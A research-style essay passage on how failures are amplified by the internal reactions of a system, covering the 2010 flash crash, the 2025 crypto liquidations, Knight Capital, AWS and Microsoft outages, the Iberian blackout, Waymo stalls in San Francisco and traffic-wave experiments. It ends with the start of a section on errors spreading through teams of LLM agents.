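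Yueshen, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, adds that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. At the widest gap, someone could have bought E-mini contracts for over 1% less than buyers were offering for the equivalent fund. Menkveld and Yueshen estimated that the large seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million as a result. This is compatible with the regulators' account, since arbitrageurs are among the buyers who can withdraw. But prices might also diverge because a crash is beginning, and Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive" in their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*.

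At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders, and an auction set the price at which trading resumed. The E-mini stabilised at once and soon began to recover. The pause didn't cover individual shares, and many of them kept falling. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then traded at $39.51 a minute later.

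Aldrich and colleagues found a possible cause of the recovery other than the pause that preceded it. As the crash began, reports of trades in the equivalent fund started to arrive late, so traders may have been seeing old prices without knowing it. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery followed immediately. The delays may have frightened buyers away, or they may simply have been a result of heavy trading. The recovery may also have required both the pause and the labels.

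Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". With so many candidate causes, that still seems right. There is good evidence that internal amplification was strong, but much weaker evidence about which reactions mattered most.

### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges offer perpetual futures, contracts without an expiry date that let people bet on a price with mostly borrowed money. If losses leave a trader with too little collateral, the exchange's software closes the position, which is called a liquidation. Closing a bet on a rising price means selling, which lowers the price and brings other traders who made the same bet closer to liquidation. On 10 October 2025, news of further American tariffs on Chinese goods set off the largest day of liquidations on record in these markets.

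One exchange, Hyperliquid, publishes every forced sale. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) used those records to measure the loop directly. In the half-hour from 20:50 UTC, each 1% of downward price movement forced about $59 million of sales through the exchange's order book, and each $1 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.0033%. A 1% fall therefore caused a further fall of about 0.2%, a loop gain of 0.2, up from 0.03 the day before.

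On these figures, forced sales on Hyperliquid account for about a fifth of the price fall in that half-hour. Garcia Seuma's second estimate is lower. Forced sales through the order book came to $644 million in the first half-hour and $733 million in total, 1.14 times as much, which implies a gain of 0.12. This calculation counts all forced sales in the first half-hour as the initial shock. But liquidation software reacts far faster than that, so many of those sales, which made up 88% of the total, may have been reactions to earlier ones. For this reason, 1.14 is better read as a minimum.

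The loop was weak partly because most of the forced selling never reached the order book. A backstop fund at Hyperliquid absorbed 63% of it, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. If all the forced selling had gone through the order book and each dollar had moved the price as much as before, the loop's gain would have been about 0.5.

When their insurance funds run out, exchanges use auto-deleveraging, which forcibly closes the profitable bets on the other side of the losing ones. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the amount closed this way on Hyperliquid that day at $2.05 billion, concentrated in five minutes. According to *Autodeleveraging* (2025), several exchanges used it at the same time after liquidations had exhausted their funds. Auto-deleveraging avoids a sale on the open market, but a trader who held the profitable bet to offset a loss elsewhere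 loses that protection and may then have to sell something else.

The estimate of a fifth has two large gaps, both of which Garcia Seuma recognises in some form. It counts forced sales on other exchanges as outside influences, although all the exchanges share roughly one price. If forced sales elsewhere were four times as large and moved the common price as much per dollar, the gain for all exchanges together would be close to 1. This is hard to check because, as the companion study *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) explains, Binance, a much larger exchange, no longer publishes individual liquidations.

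The estimate also leaves out traders who stopped offering to buy. For six major cryptocurrencies on Hyperliquid, the cost of trading a given amount rose to between three and nine times its normal level. The buyers' withdrawal is also an internal reaction, and it makes every sale, forced or not, lower prices more. A fifth is therefore a reasonable figure for the liquidation loop within one exchange, but not for the internal share of the whole crash. The tariff news clearly triggered the crash, but how far prices would have fallen on the news alone is unknown.

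### Knight Capital: an internal fault with little amplification

A failure can begin inside a system without growing through the reactions of its members. In late July 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on only seven of its eight order-handling servers. When the software went into use on 1 August, one of its settings activated obsolete code on the eighth server. That code kept sending orders because it didn't detect that customers had already received their shares. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while handling 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million.

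The fault moved the prices of some shares sharply, but most of the loss fell on Knight. Many of the firms on the other side of its trades made money, so they had no reason to repeat the error. The clearest amplification came from Knight's own staff, who tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those as well.

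The size of the loss is therefore a poor sign of endogenous risk. Knight lost hundreds of millions of dollars with little feedback between firms, whereas the two booksellers apparently lost nothing even though the loop gain between their pricing programs was well above 1.

### How common are such loops, and what would have happened without them?

Eisen thought the price spiral he stumbled on could not be the only one of its kind. He was probably right, but his case doesn't show how many others there are. If two pricing programs multiply each other's prices by factors whose product is below 1, the price doesn't spiral upward and nobody writes about it. To find the base rate, someone would have to count the pairs of programs that follow each other's prices, including those whose prices never spiral.

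Garcia Seuma made this kind of comparison for seven crypto crashes, including the one in October 2025. In a model of the liquidation loop, the estimated branching ratio often rose before a crash, but it also rose during similar price declines that didn't turn into crashes. It was above the median for comparable declines in only four of the seven cases, close to what chance would produce. Someone reporting on only one of the crashes could easily have presented the rise as a cause.

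Aldrich and colleagues compared the flash crash with 9 August 2011, another tense day with even heavier message traffic. During the same hour of the afternoon, E-mini prices followed a similar path, except that there was no sudden plunge. This suggests that a busy, tense market isn't enough to cause a flash crash, but it doesn't show which of the remaining differences was decisive.

It is easy to work out what would have happened to the book's price without the loop. If bordeebook had kept its price at $134.97, profnath's program would have asked $134.74 and stayed there. Nobody can do the same for the flash crash, because the events can't be repeated and, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, researchers don't have the code of the trading programs that were active that day. Estimates of the internal share therefore rest on a formula for how far prices would have moved if the other traders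 had behaved normally, but how traders behave during a crash is in dispute.

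## Case reports: failures in cloud services, power grids and vehicle fleets

Unlike the researchers who studied the flash crash, a company that runs a cloud service or a fleet of cars has the code and logs of its own programs. After a serious failure, it may publish a timeline accurate to the minute, but the company is investigating itself. These failures can last much longer than a flash crash, because a service may stay down for hours after engineers have removed the original fault.

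### Failures that outlast their trigger

Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). In a metastable failure, a trigger pushes a system into a bad state, usually overload, and the system's own reaction keeps it there after the trigger is gone.

The best-known reaction of this kind is the retry: a program that gets no answer in time sends its request again. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600, and requests start to fail. Retries double the load to 1,400, so the overload continues even after capacity returns to 1,000.

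Suppose a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second is receiving 800 when it has a brief outage. Senders retry each failed request once, so 1,600 requests arrive each second. A queue builds up, and soon every answer arrives after the sender has stopped waiting. The sender treats the late answer as a failure and tries again, which keeps the load at 1,600. The doubled load doesn't fit within the service's capacity until demand falls below 500 original requests a second.

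At any demand between 500 and 1,000, this service can therefore be either healthy or stuck, depending on its recent history. Operators could run it smoothly at 800 for a year without seeing any sign that it could get stuck.

The example assumes that work on timed-out requests is wasted. If the service instead immediately rejected the excess and answered 1,000 requests a second before they timed out, 62.5% of the attempts would succeed. Only 300 of the next 800 requests would need a second attempt, so the load would fall to 1,100, then to about 870, ending the overload.

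Metastable failures make it easier to estimate how much of an outage had internal causes. Without the retries, the service would have recovered soon after the trigger ended, so nearly all the later downtime is internal. This estimate covers only downtime, not the harm the outage caused.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had 15 major outages over a decade, and Huang and colleagues classed four of them as metastable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, May 2025) proposed models that predict when a service is vulnerable to such failures. AWS had another metastable failure in October 2025.

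### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into the addresses of machines. AWS updates DynamoDB's DNS entry with two kinds of program that act without human approval. A Planner regularly produces a new plan of which machines should receive traffic, and three Enactors at separate sites apply the plans.

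According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one Enactor was unusually slow on the night of 19 October 2025. Before starting, it had checked that its plan was newer than the previous one. But by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, another Enactor had installed a much newer plan there, and the slow Enactor overwrote it with its own older plan. The faster Enactor then deleted the older plan in a routine clean-up, although that plan was now the one in use. The deletion emptied DynamoDB's entry at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

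The trigger was therefore internal, an interaction between two copies of the same program. Each copy followed its rules, and neither would have emptied the entry on its own. AWS does not explain why the first Enactor was delayed.

Engineers restored the entry at 2:25 a.m., and customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40. The wider disruption lasted 14½ hours, until 2:20 p.m., and about four-fifths of that time came after engineers had fixed the original fault.

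| Time on 20 October | What was failing | What kept it failing | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:25–5:28 a.m. | Launches of new virtual machines | Leases expired before a manager program could renew them | Held back new work and restarted the manager |
| 5:28–10:36 a.m. | Network connections of new virtual machines | A backlog of delayed updates | Reduced the load until the backlog cleared |
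| 5:30 a.m.–2:09 p.m. | Some load balancers, which share traffic among machines | Faulty health checks removed working machines | Switched off automatic removal at 9:36 |

The lease problem closely resembles the retry example. The manager program keeps a lease on each physical server and has to check in with the server every few minutes. These checks require DynamoDB, so many leases ran out during the database outage. When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that its attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began restarting the manager's machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease.

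The network backlog was accumulated work rather than a feedback loop, but it started a loop in the load balancers. Health checks on new machines whose network connections weren't ready yet alternated between failing and passing. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system, which delayed more checks and led the software to remove more capacity. When engineers switched off the automatic removal, the connection errors stopped. Disabling the reaction in this way is close to the experiment needed to measure an internal share, although other repairs under way at the same time may have contributed to the recovery.

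Whether the trigger was internal also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) describes metastable failures as responses to an external shock. The loss of DynamoDB was external to the lease manager but internal to AWS as a whole, and the entire outage was external to a customer's business.

AWS names the defect in the DNS software as the root cause. The defect explains why DynamoDB failed, but not why customers still had trouble at noon. AWS plans changes to address both problems, including a limit on how much capacity failed health checks can remove.

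### Microsoft, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, could not open their mailboxes. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers, which connect users to the mail system. Three ordinary conditions together exposed it: maintenance had reduced capacity, the Teams chat service had moved its traffic to the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak.

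Under this load, the defect made servers stop responding. Software then automatically sent their traffic to healthy servers around the world, and many of those stopped too. This is the mechanism in load redistribution models, except that here all the servers had the same hidden weakness. Spiker (2026) reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that the faulty software had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble, so the defect alone was not enough to bring the servers down. Microsoft's tests had missed it because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines.

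CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports that maintenance had removed nearly 14% of the gateway capacity. That alone raises the load on the remaining servers by about 16%. Fourteen minutes into the outage, half of the 32 worst-affected locations were handling less than half their normal traffic. At the worst point, over 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive.

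Users' devices kept trying to connect, opening as many as 68% more connections than expected, while the number that carried a response fell by about 73%. At those levels, only about one attempt in six got a response. Traffic began to recover after nearly 18 hours.

CircleID compares the slow recovery to a metastable failure, because servers that came back online faced a surge of retries that threatened to overwhelm them again. Microsoft instead says recovery was slow because engineers first had to find the defect, then restart, patch and again restart a very large number of affected servers.

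Both explanations may be partly right, but they imply different internal shares. The servers stayed down after Teams had moved its traffic away and the American working day had ended. Retries could have caused this, but so could servers that never recover without a restart. The defect also remained until the fix was in place, so part of the 18 hours was ordinary repair work, though the published figures don't show how much. The starting time is uncertain too. The traffic data put it at about 17:35 UTC, but *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded the first impact at 16:20.

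### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel included members from the Spanish and Portuguese grid companies, but its leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect.

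Some lines in Spain contributed to the blackout by carrying too little power, whereas in most models of blackouts lines fail because they carry too much. A lightly loaded high-voltage line tends to raise the voltage, and other equipment has to lower it by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Many generators can do this, as can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high.

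ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes how the grid reached this condition. Late that morning, the flow of power began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators stopped the oscillations, but their measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. They had also disconnected reactors when the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch the rest on by hand, which took too long.

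Then generators began to disconnect:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW lost in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW lost in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW lost across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:29 | Complete blackout |

The last time comes from Digital Substation. The whole sequence took 32 seconds, far too little for anyone to intervene.

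Automatic protection caused the amplification. A generator disconnects to avoid damage when the voltage gets dangerously high. It then stops absorbing reactive power, and the lines that carried its output carry less power. Both effects raise the voltage for the remaining generators, so more of them disconnect. Value-at-risk limits can have a similar effect in a falling market.

Spain and Portugal had an automatic defence that disconnects customers to restore the balance between supply and demand when generation is lost. It worked as designed, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

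The two countries lost about 31,500 MW of demand, nearly 90 times the 355 MW that tripped in Granada. This ratio overstates how much the loop amplified the Granada trip, because the voltage was already rising for other reasons. It is still evidence of systemic fragility, since a grid of this size can normally cope with losing 355 MW. According to Digital Substation, the operators had calculated that morning that the grid could withstand the loss of any single component.

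The margin between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which generators disconnect was small because Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. The panel found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or didn't suit the needs of the grid. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This is good evidence that most of the damage came from the grid's reaction, although it depends on how accurate the simulations are.

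Restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, as operators restarted power stations and reconnected the network in stages. The recovery was slow, but this was not a metastable failure, because no feedback loop kept the grid from recovering once the generators had stopped.

The dispute over blame for the Iberian blackout has mostly been about renewable energy. Euronews (2026) reports that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables, and that the Spanish government rejected those doubts. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said that the problem was voltage control, not renewables (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, 2026).

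The panel's findings partly support both sides. Many wind and solar generators absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they didn't respond when the voltage changed. But some conventional power stations, which were supposed to help control the voltage, absorbed less reactive power than the rules required and faced no financial penalty. Cortinas seems to have the better argument, because the panel says the technology to fix these problems already exists.

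The panel left questions of liability to national authorities. Modern Power Systems reports that the panel was still missing some information from Spanish companies when it published its first findings in October 2025. The physical mechanism is therefore better established than each company's part in it.

### Stalled cars in San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

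This trigger was external. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes they ask a person at a remote centre to confirm that it's safe to go and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that these requests caused no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at intersections waiting for answers, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

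The cars followed the same rule and sent their requests for help to the same queue. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If, hypothetically, each request took a minute, the operators could answer 70 a minute. At 60 requests a minute, there would be hardly any wait. At 80, the queue would grow by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and a car joining the queue would wait more than four minutes. A car that would have had no trouble on its own can therefore get stuck because many others have asked for help at the same time.

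Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the confirmation rule dates from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The fleet, like the Millennium Bridge, worked well until numbers passed a certain threshold, and experience below that threshold gave little warning of what would happen above it.

There are signs that the disruption was amplified further on the streets. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to free certain cars first. Stalled cars also added to the congestion, which can cause more stops. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, stalled cars blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. Blocking firefighters from the substation fire could have created a feedback loop by prolonging the power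 cut, but there is no evidence that it did.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not continue without outside help. KQED and SFCTA both describe these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, which is impossible with 829 cars in the area. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total also includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic, so we can't tell from it how much of the disruption came from the queue.

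Waymo blamed the citywide gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. Myrna Melgar, who chaired a city hearing on the incident, told KQED that Waymo's support infrastructure was adequate for day-to-day operations but not for disasters. Her criticism seems fair, because power cuts are a known hazard and a company can test a shared queue in simulation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. If the cars lost contact with the remote centre, the power cut directly caused some of the stops, and more operators would not have helped.

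The city and the company also disagree about when the trouble began. The Voice of San Francisco quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency director, as saying that problems with the cars started "almost immediately". Her staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. Waymo did not tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic, so nobody outside the company can say how much worse they made the gridlock.

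### The same fault everywhere at once

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

The CrowdStrike failure crashed a huge number of computers, but there was almost no amplification among them. Each computer crashed because it had received the same file, and would have crashed even if all the others had been switched off. This was a common-mode failure with a branching ratio close to zero. The trigger was external to the customers' computers, but it counts as internal if the system is defined to include CrowdStrike.

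Recovery was slow here too. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they started up, before they could download a correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. Reducing demand can free a service stuck in a retry loop, but it would not have fixed these machines because they still had the bad file. A long outage after the trigger is removed is therefore not enough to identify a metastable failure.

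Microsoft's gateways in 2026 also shared a defect, but it did no visible harm for months, whereas CrowdStrike's file crashed machines as soon as they loaded it. A heavy load then exposed Microsoft's defect, and each server that failed increased the load on the others. Keeping some servers free of the defect would have protected them and given the traffic somewhere to go, while keeping one computer free of CrowdStrike's file would have protected only that computer.

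It can be hard to tell whether separate outages have a common cause. In *Incidents in the news*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) lists nine outages between 12 and 17 November 2026, at organisations including Microsoft, Anthropic, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency (NSA). Bank executives and the NSA reportedly told Congress that the outages were related to work on security fixes. If so, an outside pressure made several systems fail in the same week without any of them affecting another. But Hochstein found explicit reporting of such work in only one of the nine cases, the NSA's. In its account of its outage, Microsoft lists planned maintenance among the conditions but doesn't say that the maintenance involved security fixes.

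## Road experiments: how a small change of speed grows along a line of cars

Researchers can rerun a traffic jam on a test track with one of its causes removed, which nobody can do with a blackout or a flash crash. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, put 22 cars on a flat circular road 230 metres long. The cars started evenly spaced at about 30 km/h, and the drivers had to follow the car ahead safely while trying to keep that speed.

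Traffic flowed smoothly for a while. Then the gaps between the cars began to vary slightly, and the variations grew. Within about three minutes, a jam of five cars had formed. Cars at the front of the jam drove away as others arrived at the back, so the jam moved backward round the ring at about 20 km/h, the same speed as jams on real motorways.

The ring had no junction, hill or accident to cause the jam. It began with the slight unevenness of human driving, so both the initial disturbance and its amplification came from inside the system. Sugiyama and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck, such as a slip road, is only a trigger that packs cars together until small variations in speed grow instead of dying out.

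The experiment proves that a jam can form without a bottleneck, but it can't show how many real jams start that way. Sugiyama and colleagues also chose how crowded the road was. They gave each car only about ten metres of road, including its own length, and they acknowledge that this was hard for the drivers at such a speed.

### Growth from one car to the next

A line of cars is string stable if a change of speed doesn't grow as it passes from each car to the next. The gain is the size of the follower's speed change divided by the size of the leader's. It depends on how quickly the leader's speed goes up and down, because a follower may smooth out a quick flutter but exaggerate a slow swing. String stability therefore requires

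|V_follower(ω) / V_leader(ω)| ≤ 1 for every frequency ω

where V(ω) is the part of a car's speed variation that has frequency ω.

Suppose the gain is 1.1 and the first car slows by 1 km/h. The next car slows by 1.1 km/h and the one after that by 1.21 km/h. The twentieth follower slows by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 km/h. With a gain of 0.9, it would slow by only 0.12 km/h.

This gain differs from the loop gain in a falling market, where a seller's own sales cause it further losses. On a straight road, the disturbance travels only backward, so the line amplifies it without a feedback loop between the cars, and the driver who started it never feels it. On a ring, the disturbance returns to that driver. If all 22 cars have a gain of 1.1, it comes back about eight times as large, and it keeps growing until some cars have to stop.

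### Why delay and short gaps raise the gain

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver has set, but slows the car when necessary to keep a gap to the car ahead. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, approximated such systems with the rule

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − g₀ − h × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

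The desired gap is a fixed distance g₀ plus the distance the car covers in h seconds, where h is called the time gap. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts. The measurements of the gap and of the other car's speed are out of date by a short delay τ.

Because of the delay, the follower keeps its old speed for a moment after the leader slows, and the gap shrinks. To widen it again, the follower has to go slower than the leader, so the dip in speed gets deeper.

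A long time gap works against this. If h is 2 seconds, slowing by 1 metre per second shortens the desired gap by 2 metres, so the follower can let the gap shrink and brake gently. If h is 0.8 seconds, it has only 0.8 metres to spare. Without any delay, the rule is string stable if

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

A car that keeps a fixed distance at all speeds has h = 0 and can never meet this condition.

The table applies the rule to the values that Gunter and colleagues fitted to one large saloon car at its shortest following setting.

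| Version of the rule | Highest gain per car | Growth over seven cars |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted (h = 0.82 s, τ = 0.95 s) | 1.28 | 5.6 times |
| No delay | 1.13 | 2.4 times |
| Time gap doubled | 1.15 | 2.7 times |
| No delay and time gap doubled | 1.04 | 1.3 times |

These are worst cases, in which the leader's speed rises and falls steadily at the frequency that is amplified most (about once every 35 seconds for the fitted car). A single dip in speed grows less because it contains many frequencies.

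### Tests of cruise control on sale

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, recording more than 1,200 miles of driving. A lead car changed its speed on a fixed schedule and the test car followed on cruise control. In some runs the lead car alternated between 55 mph and either 49 or 45 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. In others it slowed by 6, 10, 15 or 20 mph for five seconds and then sped up again.

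They fitted the rule to each car's response and used it to judge string stability. All seven car models were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following settings. Removing the delay would not have made any of them stable, because the left-hand side of the condition above has to reach 2 and the fitted values give only 0.3 to 0.9.

This verdict comes from a fitted model, which Gunter and colleagues checked directly for only one of the seven cars, the saloon. Seven identical saloons, at their shortest following setting, drove behind a lead car at 50 mph, and the lead car then slowed by 6 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one in front. The last slowed by about 25 mph before its cruise control, which didn't work below 25 mph, switched off. On average, the drop in speed grew by a factor of about 1.23 from one car to the next. The fitted model had predicted a final drop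 of 21 mph, so if anything it understated this growth.

A string-unstable car can still damp some disturbances. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found this for a 2015 electric car in lines of moderate length, in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*. Cruise control may also be better than the human drivers it replaces, but the seven-model study did not test this.

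Cars that communicate could do better, because a follower could learn that a car far ahead is braking before the car in front has slowed. Gunter and colleagues cite experiments in which connected cars achieved string stability, even with human drivers among them, but in 2019 no car on sale had this kind of connection. More recent figures tend to come from simulations. For example, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Modeling Study Estimates Connected and Automated Vehicles Reduce Fuel Consumption* (2025) gives a reduction in fuel consumption of up to 18%.

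### One car that stops the wave

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the ring experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre track. They waited for a wave to form and then changed how one car drove. It held roughly the average speed of the traffic instead of copying every change of speed ahead, so the gap in front of it opened when the car ahead sped up and closed when that car braked.

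One such car can be enough because the gains of the cars around a ring multiply. If 20 drivers each have a gain of 1.1, together they enlarge a disturbance by a factor of 6.7 per lap. If the remaining car passes on only a tenth of the disturbance it receives, the gain per lap falls to 0.67 and the wave dies out.

Stern and colleagues did three runs. The changes below compare the period with a wave to the best period with control.

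| Run | Who controlled the speed | Spread of speeds | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Program, with a target speed set by people | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
| B | Trained human driver | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| C | Program that estimated the average speed itself | −55% | −28% | −74% | −3% |

In run A the wave returned when the researchers set the target speed too high, weakened when they lowered it, and returned again after they switched the program off. In run B it came back when the driver returned to normal driving. This is strong evidence that the one car's behaviour had been damping the wave. Run B also shows that the benefit comes from how the car is driven and doesn't require automation.

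The sizes of the effects are less certain. Fuel use in run A fell by 43% in the best period, but by only about a third on average over all the time under control. The program ran twice at the same target speed in that run, for less than a minute each time, and fuel use was 18% higher the second time. The other drivers had instructions to close any gap that opened, so that they wouldn't smooth out the wave themselves. Drivers without such instructions might produce weaker waves, leaving less for the controlled car to remove.

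Even so, the ring experiment gives an unusually direct estimate of how much of the disturbance was internal. Changing how one car reacted removed between half and four-fifths of the spread in speeds, while the road and the number of cars stayed the same. Most of the disturbance therefore came from the way the drivers reacted to one another.

### A hundred cars on a Tennessee motorway

On a real motorway, drivers can change lanes to fill a gap. In November 2022 the CIRCLES project took 100 partly automated cars onto Interstate 24 near Nashville in the morning rush hour. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a central server suggested speeds to the cars, using reports from the cars and traffic data about three minutes old. Each car combined the suggestion with its own measurements. The cars did not communicate directly with each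 other.

The clearest published measurement covers only one of the 100 cars. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) followed that car through a single wave, using 276 roadside cameras that tracked all the traffic. The variance of speed was 52% lower in the 400 metres behind the car than in the 1,400 metres ahead of it. Stern and colleagues reported standard deviation, which is the square root of variance. Measured that way, the reduction was about 31%, smaller than in any run on the ring.

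The effect was also local. Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car, and over the full 1,400 metres behind it the variance was slightly higher than ahead of it. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave passed through undamped. This supports the claim that the car caused the difference, but one wave on one morning isn't enough to establish how reliable the effect is.

Results for the whole fleet are less settled. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) report a simulation in which controlling 4% of cars raised fuel economy by 9.1%. They say their road data suggest that the cars reduced traffic waves, but they call this finding preliminary. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a second-hand summary of a post by the Berkeley team, puts the energy saving on the road at 15–20% around the controlled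 cars. This figure is hard to assess without an uncertainty range or a description of the comparison traffic.

The test week offered few chances to measure the full system. On Monday most of the cars used their ordinary cruise control, and on Tuesday bad weather kept the main fleet off the road. The server went offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday. On Thursday it responded slowly or not at all, because the computation for each request had grown exponentially. Friday was the only day when all 100 cars ran without a reported fault.

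These faults show a drawback of central coordination. If 100 cars rely on a server to help them damp waves, they can all lose that help at once, much as the shared queue for remote help failed Waymo's fleet in San Francisco. Hayat and colleagues gave their car a fallback that worked without the server.

They also had to prevent a feedback loop in the car's software. When the radar stopped detecting the car ahead, the program could underestimate the speed of the traffic and drive too slowly. The gap then stayed too large for the radar to detect the other car again, so the program did not speed up. To break the loop, they made the program gradually increase its estimate of the gap whenever the radar lost the signal.

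### From cars to other agents

The evidence for an internal cause is stronger here than for any of the market crashes or outages described earlier, because the researchers set the conditions and could switch the suspected cause on and off. The cruise-control tests also show a weakness in testing agents alone or in pairs. One saloon turned a 6 mph dip in speed into one of about 7.4 mph, which would hardly have worried anyone watching two cars, and the danger appeared only in a line of eight.

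The measured gains, however, apply only to cars. Multiplying gains along the line is reasonable there because each car reacts mainly to one neighbour, through a physical quantity that all cars measure in the same way, and its rule stays the same during the drive. Some CIRCLES programs had learned their rule by trial and error, but they did so in simulation before the test. An LLM agent that receives a wrong figure may copy it, correct it or draw a new and worse conclusion from it, so no single gain describes how the error spreads.

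Agents that learn or bargain may also respond to the safeguard itself. On the single-lane ring, no other driver could move into the gap in front of the controlled car. Stern and colleagues warn that on a motorway a large gap may encourage drivers to change lanes, which can start new waves. A trading agent that held back to steady a market could face a similar problem if its rivals learned to predict when it would buy.

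## Experiments: how one error spreads through a team of LLM agents

LLM agents often work in teams that divide a task. One agent may look up figures, a second calculate with them, a third write a report and a fourth review it. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) points out that one model's output becomes the next model's input. A false statement can then become a premise for all the later work.

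*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of a company whose cost of sales was $63.1 billion. The first agent misreports this as $71.2 billion. The second uses that figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3%, and the third attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption. The fourth has no access to the accounts, so it checks only whether the report is consistent, and approves it.

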